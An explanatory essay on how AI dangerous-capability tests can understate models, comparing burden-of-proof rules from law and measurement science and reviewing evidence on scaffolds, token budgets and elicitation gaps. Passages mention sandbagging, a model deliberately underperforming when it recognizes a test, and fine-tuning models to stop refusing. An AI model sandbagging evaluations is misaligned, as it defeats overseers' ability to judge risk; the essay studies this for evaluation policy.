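# Who should bear the doubt when AI capability tests may understate a model by an unknown amount

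## What is under-elicitation, and what does a burden rule decide?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out AI research without human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet that definition. For example, a model that writes endless propaganda changes little for someone who has no audience.

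A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds are meant to match precautions to the danger, because locking down every model as if it could build weapons would be expensive and mostly protect nobody. On the public page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the safeguards it planned in 2024 for models that reached certain thresholds, including filters on what users type and what the model writes, checks on who gets access, and tighter security around the weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere.

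OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the classification obliged the company to add safeguards. Safeguards take resources, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing.

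OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do "with the right tools and access," while a test shows what the model did with whatever the testers gave it.

### Elicitation and the gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes most of the usual methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Prompting takes the least effort. Testers word the request so that the model plans ahead or splits the task into steps. They can also give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access. A scaffold is a program around the model that feeds results back to it and has it revise its work over many rounds. With repeated attempts, the model answers several times and testers keep the best answer. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself. Testers train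 it on examples of the task, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved model performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

A model's demonstrated capability is what it did in the tests people ran. Its latent capability is what it could do with the best prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is latent capability minus demonstrated capability, and a test under-elicits when the gap is above zero.

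Under-elicitation often has mundane causes. A bug in the scaffold may cut off half the instructions, or the model may refuse a task it could do because of ethical objections, or submit its first answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. Even companies with strong reasons to be careful make such mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including prompts for step-by-step reasoning and picking the best of several answers, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

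The term "latent capability" is useless without some limit, because with unlimited further training almost any model could learn to do almost anything. The sensible limit is what a relevant user could plausibly get out of the model, which depends on who the user is. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so the same model offers less to an amateur than to a hostile state. A limit based on human users doesn't apply when a model acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a model pursuing ends its makers never intended might use abilities that no tester had managed to draw out.

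Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous ability. The threshold is 50, and the developer wants to release the model without the stronger safeguards. Real thresholds are mostly written in words, as OpenAI's were for Astra, and testers pick a score to represent them. Assume they picked well, so that the only doubt is about elicitation. The 40 is the model's demonstrated capability and a null result, meaning a test outcome below the threshold. Nobody involved knows the size of the elicitation gap. If it is 3 points, latent capability is 43, which is below the threshold, and the developer is right. If it is 10 points or more, the model has reached the threshold and the test missed it.

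### Why the error runs one way

If a model breaks into a practice network, testers know it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor scaffold, too few attempts or the wrong instructions. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a model.

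Ordinary measurement noise, unlike under-elicitation, can push a score up or down. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will do about as well on other questions from the same set, give or take some luck. Adding questions shrinks that error but not the elicitation gap, because it only measures the badly prompted model's performance more precisely. The developer in the example could repeat the test a hundred times, average exactly 40, and still not know whether the gap is 3 points or 15.

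Tests can overstate ability too. A model may have seen the answers in its training data or guessed correctly by luck, and success on a narrow practice task may not carry over to a real target. But testers can review the record of a suspicious success and discard it. They can also review the record of a failure, and often learn whether a bug or a real mistake in reasoning was to blame. But that record can't show the attempt the model would have made in a better set-up.

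A null result still has some weight, depending on how hard the testers tried and whom they are guarding against. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testing could in principle give real assurance if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers might manage that if they could fine-tune the model and attackers could not, which requires that nobody steal the weights. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing tests fell short. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers, holds that current tests still cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research ability, but added that ruling this out with confidence was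 becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a capable enough model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. Anyone who concludes from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

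### The parts of a burden

Somebody has to give the developer an answer while the size of the gap is still in doubt. Courts face the same problem when a trial leaves the facts unclear, and lawyers treat it as a question of the burden of proof. That phrase long covered two separate duties, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is a party's obligation to come forward with evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

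A complete burden rule settles who must produce evidence, who must persuade the decision-maker, how strong the evidence has to be, and who loses if the question stays open. The required strength varies with the kind of case. An American civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In court, the side that must persuade the decision-maker also loses if the question stays open. A policy on AI releases could separate the two, for example by requiring a developer to run extensive tests but allowing the release if the results are inconclusive.

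*Greenwich Collieries* concerned who should win when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The evidence on each side was equally convincing on whether he had the disease and whether it had totally disabled him. He won under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because a federal statute put the burden of persuasion on the party seeking the award, so a claimant had to lose a tie.

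The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) is an even clearer example, because the same judge ruled for each side in turn. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district offered him. After a three-day hearing, the judge thought the evidence was close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden on whichever side asks for relief, here the parents.

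O'Connor, who also wrote that opinion, remarked that very few cases end in a true tie. Courts therefore seldom need the tie-break, but it would come up constantly in capability testing. A score of 40 is perhaps not a perfect tie, since it is some evidence for the developer, but how strong that evidence is depends on the gap between measured and true capability, which is unknown. In practice, whoever loses open questions under the rule will lose most cases where the only evidence is a null result.

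Courts usually require the side asking for something to prove its case, but that rule does not apply neatly here because the law determines which side is asking. The developer is asking if it must apply for permission to release a model, but the regulator is asking if it must go to a judge to stop the release. The same score of 40 can then lead to opposite outcomes even when both sides agree on the evidence.

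The Schaffers also argued that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The Court answered that parents already had a right to the school's records and to an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. The argument looks stronger at first for AI, since the developer holds the model, and it is a good reason to make the developer run the tests. It is a weaker reason to rule against the developer when the question stays open, because the developer doesn't know how much the tests may understate the model either.

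### Risk, uncertainty and three possible rules

If there were reliable odds for the size of the gap, a rule could be built around them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when no well-founded probabilities are available. The gap in a newly trained model looks more like Knightian uncertainty than insurable risk, although experience with earlier models may help in estimating it.

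Lawmakers and developers have three main kinds of burden rule to choose from, and each would handle the model that scored 40 differently.

A safety margin keeps a distance below the threshold, so a margin of 15 points would put the pass mark at 35 and hold the model back, while a margin of 5 would put it at 45 and let the model through. (Inspectors who have measured the error of their instruments can size such a strip from the error, and call it a guard band; for elicitation nobody has the corresponding figure.)

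Under an effort standard, the score of 40 counts only if the developer shows that its elicitation met stated requirements for amount and quality.

A default presumption is what everyone must treat as true about the model until someone rebuts it with enough evidence. If the presumption is that the model has reached 50, the developer must add the safeguards or find better evidence. If the presumption is that it has not, the developer may release the model until someone else shows otherwise.

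## How is doubt shared when the measurement error is known?

A guard band works because the inspector knows how much a reading tends to differ from the true value. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for using that knowledge in pass/fail decisions.

Suppose the law caps mercury in a factory's waste water at 50 nanograms per liter, and a laboratory measures a sample at 48. The laboratory knows from earlier checks that its readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.5. Metrologists call this the standard uncertainty, u. They usually double it to get the expanded uncertainty, U, which is 3 here, and report the result as 48 ± 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that wide contains the true value about 95% of the time.

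The legal limit is 2 units above the reading, or 1.33 standard uncertainties. About 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so that is the chance that the water exceeds the limit. The formula comes from JCGM 106, the usual reference on such decisions. A joint committee of international measurement bodies wrote it, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

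The 9% also depends on a flat prior, meaning that before the test nobody had reason to think one mercury level more likely than another. If the factory's earlier samples had clustered around 40 with a standard deviation of 2, the best estimate for this sample would fall to about 45, and the chance of a breach would fall to roughly 1 in 40,000.

### Where to put the pass mark

Under simple acceptance, the pass mark is the limit itself, and the water passes. Metrologists also call this rule "shared risk", because both sides bear some risk of a wrong decision. A reading of 50 passes, though there is an even chance that the true value is over the limit, and a reading of 50.5 fails, though there is a 37% chance that the water is legal. The rule makes sense only if the measurement is fairly good, so people who use it usually cap the uncertainty too. In one scheme for checking measuring instruments,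 the expanded uncertainty of the check could be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument.

Guarded acceptance moves the pass mark inside the limit by a margin called a guard band. A common choice is a band one U wide, which puts the pass mark at 47, so the mercury sample fails. Even a sample that only just passes, at 47, has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, gives the risks for other widths. A band of 1.5U (a pass mark of 45.5 here) keeps the chance of a false pass below 0.16%, and a band of 3U (a pass mark of 41) keeps it below one in a million.

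The factory bears the burden of this protection. Water with a true level of 48 is legal, but under guarded acceptance it will read above 47 and fail three times out of four, compared with 9% of the time under simple acceptance. Illegal water at 51 passes a quarter of the time under simple acceptance and about 0.4% of the time under guarded acceptance.

Guarded rejection puts the band outside the limit, so an inspector who wants to prove a breach needs a reading above 53. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the speed it shows. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h.

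| Reading | Chance the true value is above 50 | Simple acceptance | Factory must prove compliance | Inspector must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.4% | passes | passes | no breach proved |
| 48 | 9% | passes | fails | no breach proved |
| 52 | 91% | fails | fails | no breach proved |
| 54 | 99.6% | fails | fails | breach proved |

Measurement can't determine which of these rules to adopt. OIML treats the choice as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone takes a reading, since the same reading can pass under one guard band and fail under another. It also holds that whoever specifies the rule takes on the risk of a wrong result. Laboratories can avoid a plain pass or fail by using four labels, under which a reading of 48 would be a "conditional pass". That label shows the doubt more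 openly, but somebody still has to decide whether the factory may empty its tanks.

### Who loses between 47 and 53

By the usual standard, a reading between 47 and 53 proves neither compliance nor a breach. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, sets a default rule. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, measurement uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying". If a reading is too close to the specification limit to settle whether a part complies, a supplier can't use it to show that the part meets the specification, and a customer can't use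 it to reject the part as defective. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Schaffer v. Weast* when it put the burden of proof on whichever side asks for relief, but the ISO standard expresses the required strength of proof as a number.

The marks at 47 and 53 come from earlier editions of the standard, which used a band one U wide. The 2017 edition requires a 95% probability that the part conforms. With a single limit, that means a band of 1.65u, which would put the marks at about 47.5 and 52.5, so the sample at 48 would still fail.

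One reason to put the doubt on the verifying party is that it can reduce that doubt by measuring more precisely. If the factory in the example switched to a method with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the guard band would shrink to 1 and the pass mark would rise to 49. Water with a true level of 48 would then fail about 2% of the time instead of 75%. Hiring an outside laboratory doesn't shift the burden, because the uncertainty still counts against the party trying to prove something.

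The rule is awkward for resellers because they are both customers and suppliers. A reseller whose measurement falls in the doubtful zone can't prove to its supplier that the part is bad or to its own customer that it is good. The standard suggests passing on the original supplier's test result.

### Counting failures in an AI test

AI testers can do a similar calculation for one kind of error, the chance error from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 60 attempts. Its true success rate, p, might still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 4.9%. Testers would therefore report a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

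*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit on the false-positive rate of an automated evaluation system. The system produced no false positives among 20 components, which gives a limit of 13.9%, within the preset tolerance of 20%.

Comparing the upper limit with a threshold amounts to guarded acceptance, because a developer that runs too few trials fails. Even if the model never succeeds, it takes 59 trials to get the limit below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%.

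Bukkapatnam and Karuturi developed this into a general method in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Testers choose a success rate as the safety threshold, then ask whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the model's true rate is below it. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than the threshold", which is weaker than its everyday sense. The method starts by assuming that the rate is not below the threshold, so whoever says the capability is absent bears the burden of persuasion.

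Their exact formulas work for small numbers of trials and allow for some successes. In 60 trials, one success instead of none raises the upper limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

They also derive power curves, which show how likely a test is to establish a conclusion when that conclusion is true. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well under a threshold of 5%, has only a 55% chance of failing all 60 attempts, so a rule that allows no successes would wrongly hold it back almost half the time. A test of 181 attempts that allows up to four successes is just as strict about the 5% threshold, and it clears the same model 96% of the time.

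Their sequential procedure saves trials by checking the evidence after each attempt with the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two candidate rates predict the results so far. If the rates are 5% and 1%, each failure multiplies the odds in favor of 1% by about 1.04, and each success divides them by 5. Testers stop when the odds reach a level fixed in advance. If that level is 20 to 1, they need 73 straight failures to conclude that the rate is 1%, and a single success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

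Testing several capabilities at once calls for a correction. If a model were at the threshold in ten separate areas and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false clearance would be about 40%. One correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% error allowance among the ten tests, so each test needs 104 clean trials instead of 59 to rule out a 5% rate.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. A developer can fix that by running more trials.

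The method assumes that the trials are independent and share one success rate. Sixty attempts may be ten tries at each of six tasks. If the model always fails or always succeeds on a given task, the testers have six independent results, and the upper limit is 39%.

### The same model with a better scaffold

The model's 4.9% limit applies only to the attempts the testers ran. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the trials were sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

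Suppose the 60 failures came from a scaffold that let the model run commands but hid the error messages, and somebody then builds one that shows them. The success rate with the new scaffold might be 2% or 60%. The 60 failures are equally probable either way, because their probability, (1 − p)^60, depends only on the old scaffold's success rate, p. The 5% limit would still be correct for the old scaffold even if the model succeeded most of the time with the new one. To infer anything about the new rate, testers would have to assume some relationship between the two scaffolds.

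An attacker may succeed without a better scaffold, by trying many times. If the true success rate per attempt were 4.9%, which 60 failures can't rule out, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Barnett and Thiergart add that real-world tasks don't come from the testers' set, and that a model may do much better on them.

Kaur calculates how much evidence zero failures provide on a benchmark the size of AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. The result shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 14 in favor of a 0.5% misbehavior rate over a 1% rate. If the rates being compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only about 1.3. A null result is almost no evidence about whether the model is incapable under any elicitation procedure, however large the benchmark.

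Skilled red-teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave, can give much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark with a 0.1% harm rate. But these figures are illustrative, and the 90% is the harder one to establish for a new model. Testers would have to know how often their campaign misses a real danger, which is the elicitation gap in another form.

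### An error with a known spread

Both the mercury calculation and the 60-trial calculation require knowing the spread of the error. For the 60 trials, the spread follows from the mathematics of independent attempts, but laboratories usually have to measure theirs. OIML describes a laboratory that tests livestock for nandrolone, a steroid that is banned as a growth promoter but occurs naturally at low levels in some animals. The laboratory added a known amount of nandrolone to ten blank samples, measured them, and found a standard deviation of 0.20 micrograms per liter. It then set a guard band of 0.37 above the legal threshold of 2.00, so a sample is suspect if it reads 2.37 or more. The laboratory also concluded from this experiment that its readings had no significant systematic error, meaning an error that pushes every reading the same way.

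The second check matters because OIML's rules assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it has recognized. The uncertainty u covers only errors that somebody has measured or estimated, so it leaves out any effect nobody has noticed. Suppose the mercury instrument reads 4 units too low and nobody knows. A sample that reads 46 passes under guarded acceptance with a stated risk of 0.4%, but the real chance that it exceeds the limit is 50%. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the problem, since every reading is low by the same amount.

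Testers do know about under-elicitation, but they have no measured size or spread with which to correct for it.

A guard band sized only from the errors that testers can measure may make matters worse. Suppose the capability threshold is 50 and a single test run has a standard uncertainty of 1.5. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the pass mark is 47, so a model that scores 48 on one run fails. If the developer averages 100 independent runs, the standard uncertainty falls to 0.15 and the pass mark rises to 49.7, so a model that averages 48 passes. An elicitation gap of 2 points would put that model at the threshold.

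## How far have tests understated what models could do?

Researchers have measured several gaps much larger than the 2 points that were enough to defeat the guard band in the last example. They keep the model fixed, change how they draw out its abilities, and compare the scores. In the best-known case, from 2024, the average score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the top of the scale. In other experiments, a more carefully engineered scaffold made no detectable difference.

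Three things can make a test score understate what a model can do. Testers may leave out an existing method for drawing out the model's abilities, often to save time or money. A better method may not have been invented yet. Or the model may recognize the test and deliberately underperform (sandbag). Evidence on this last possibility comes mostly from models that researchers trained to underperform, as in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). In Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, recognizing a test had modest effects on some behavior and limited effects on other results.

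### Methods the testers left out

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on short programs with planted security flaws. In each buffer-overflow test, the model saw a program's code and had to write an input too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess would overwrite a particular number. Overwriting the memory earned half a mark, and putting the right value there earned a full mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1.

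Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave the same model the same tests under better conditions. The original prompt had allowed only an answer, with no reasoning. Their framework, Naptime, let the model reason at length, search the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program in a debugger, over as many as 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when only the best of ten attempts counted. Counting the best of ten is fair here because the program's output shows whether an attack worked, so an attacker would know which attempt to keep.

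Extra attempts helped much less without the tools. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on one attempt and 0.20 on the best of twenty, and every success was partial. Barnett and Thiergart report the 0.05 score as 5% of vulnerabilities exploited, but because the test gives half marks for partial success, GPT-4 Turbo may not have fully exploited any.

The prompt's wording also affected scores. The original prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on the best of twenty attempts with tools. Without that sentence, the tools barely helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 with them and 0.19 with the original prompt, also on the best of twenty.

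Some of the improvement on a harder set of memory tests came from a flaw in the tests. Many of the generated programs could easily be crashed in a way the test designers had not intended. With the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-twenty score rose from 0.42 to 0.76 when it got the tools. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.55, so the gain from the tools shrank from 0.34 to 0.23.

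Glazunov and Brand thought in June 2024 that models still needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers much. That October, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. By 2026, AISI was reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking problems, which take a person up to 12 hours. A suite that a model nearly completes understates the model for a different reason: its tasks are too easy to show the limit of the model's ability.

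### Better scaffolds for recent models

Scaffolds still affect recent models' scores, but by very different amounts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, while the other two had it plan the task first. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points on the harder tasks and 4 on the easier ones.

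The 28 points may be too high. A software fault crashed many of Opus's runs with the planning scaffolds, and the figure leaves those runs out. Counting them as failures cuts it to 14. The plain loop also came with different web tools, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from planning on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Opus did best with the plain loop on the easier tasks, so a tester who chose a scaffold based on those tasks would have picked the wrong one for the harder tasks.

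On coding tasks the differences range from very large to nothing. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, found that swapping scaffolds moved a model's pass rate by 8 points at most, and only the largest difference stood out from chance. The scaffolds did change the cost, by up to 40 times as many tokens for each solved task. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.)

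METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Critics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds made models look weaker than they are in the products programmers use. To check this, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. Neither beat METR's default scaffolds. When METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on luck, Claude Code came out ahead of the default in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus's token allowance barely changed its result.

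Codex and Claude Code may have been at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively and METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored those runs.

Another method testers can leave out is running several copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the best single-agent set-up scored 74.01% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while a team of agents scored 82.07%.

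### Larger budgets

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave every model the same simple scaffold, let it submit more than one answer, and replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so the model could keep going.

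| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
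| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are rough averages, with a spread nearly as wide as the gains. The FrontierMath gain also comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

The small gains on the software tests depend on the token budget the table starts from. Published budgets for TerminalBench range from under 1 million tokens to 7.3 million, and the table starts at the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. A tester with a budget near the bottom of the published range would have missed most of that gain, while one near the top would have missed very little.

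Some of the gain from repeated answers depends on help that a real user may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer again added 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Someone who asks a model an obscure question usually can't check the answer, but someone trying to break into a computer can see whether the attack worked. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work.

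Hacking tasks show some of the largest effects of budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a determined amateur could afford.

On longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of leveling off. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get these gains. AISI later found that no model could finish its 32-step attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

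*More compute, more capability* converts the hacking results into time horizons, this time at 80% reliability. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite. But the horizon of one recent model also rose, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while staying well within the suite's range.

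According to AISI and Irregular, extra budget rarely mattered for these hacking tests until November 2025. Earlier models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer run mostly cost more. A tester who saw that pattern in early 2025 could reasonably have settled on a small budget, but keeping it would have badly understated what models released a year later could do. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually did better at large budgets because they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably.

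### Methods that did not exist yet

Testers can correct for a small budget by increasing it, but they can't correct for techniques that haven't been invented yet. METR (2024) tried to estimate how much later improvements might add to a model that had already been tested. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks of moderate difficulty, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions.

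With METR's simplest scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. The gain of about 25 points from OpenAI's training was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and outside testers could not have supplied that training. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance.

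METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's performance dramatically once the developer has trained it well to act on its own, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. The first jump may be too large because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The second jump may be too small because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds fits the tentative conclusion, but AISI's hacking results do not fit it well, because well-trained models gained a great deal from a larger budget alone.

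In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, as a common unit for comparing improvements on different tests. Suppose a model trained with an amount C scores 60 on a test, and 70 after learning to use a search engine. If a model would need 5C of training compute to score 70 without the search engine, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

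Most of the surveyed techniques improved a model as much as training it with more than 5 times the compute would have, and for some the figure was above 20. One example is Toolformer, a small model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain was more than 20. Asking a model to work step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

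Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. They had little confidence in any single estimate and often could state only a minimum. Their sample consists of techniques that somebody thought worth publishing, so the typical gain in it is probably larger than a tester should expect from an arbitrary new idea. A technique's gain can also be huge on one test and absent on another. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as more than 3,900 times the compute would have. The same training was equivalent to more than 130 times the compute on some other language tests and gave no gain on many more.

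Developers now commonly train several of these techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their models, so a tester in 2026 who added the techniques' old gains to a new model's score would count those gains twice. The range of five to twenty times that AISI still cited in 2025 describes what late-2023 techniques did for the models of that time. Converting it into points on a hacking test requires knowing how scores on that test rise with training compute.

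### How academic papers report their tests

Readers of a null result often can't tell which methods the testers used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Only 18.4% of the full texts checked gave the date of the test. Among those testing reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested.

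The study's main measure is how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time. The median lag was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a model one generation newer and one tier higher. The lag is growing by about 4 points a year. Part of the lag may come from guesses about when tests were run, since the median was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their test dates and used a model with an index score.

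Gringras and Salahshoor call this lag the "publication elicitation gap", but it differs from the elicitation gap of a single model, because a paper can test an outdated model skillfully or the newest one carelessly. They did not rerun any tests, and they warn that lagging the frontier does not measure how far a result is from the truth. But their audit shows that a regulator who relied on published failures would often be reading about weaker models tested under conditions the papers did not report.

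Secondhand accounts of the gap also need checking. Gringras and Salahshoor write that METR's 2024 work found that differences from elicitation were much larger than differences between model versions. But METR called its largest elicitation gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and its own improvements to the scaffold added far less.

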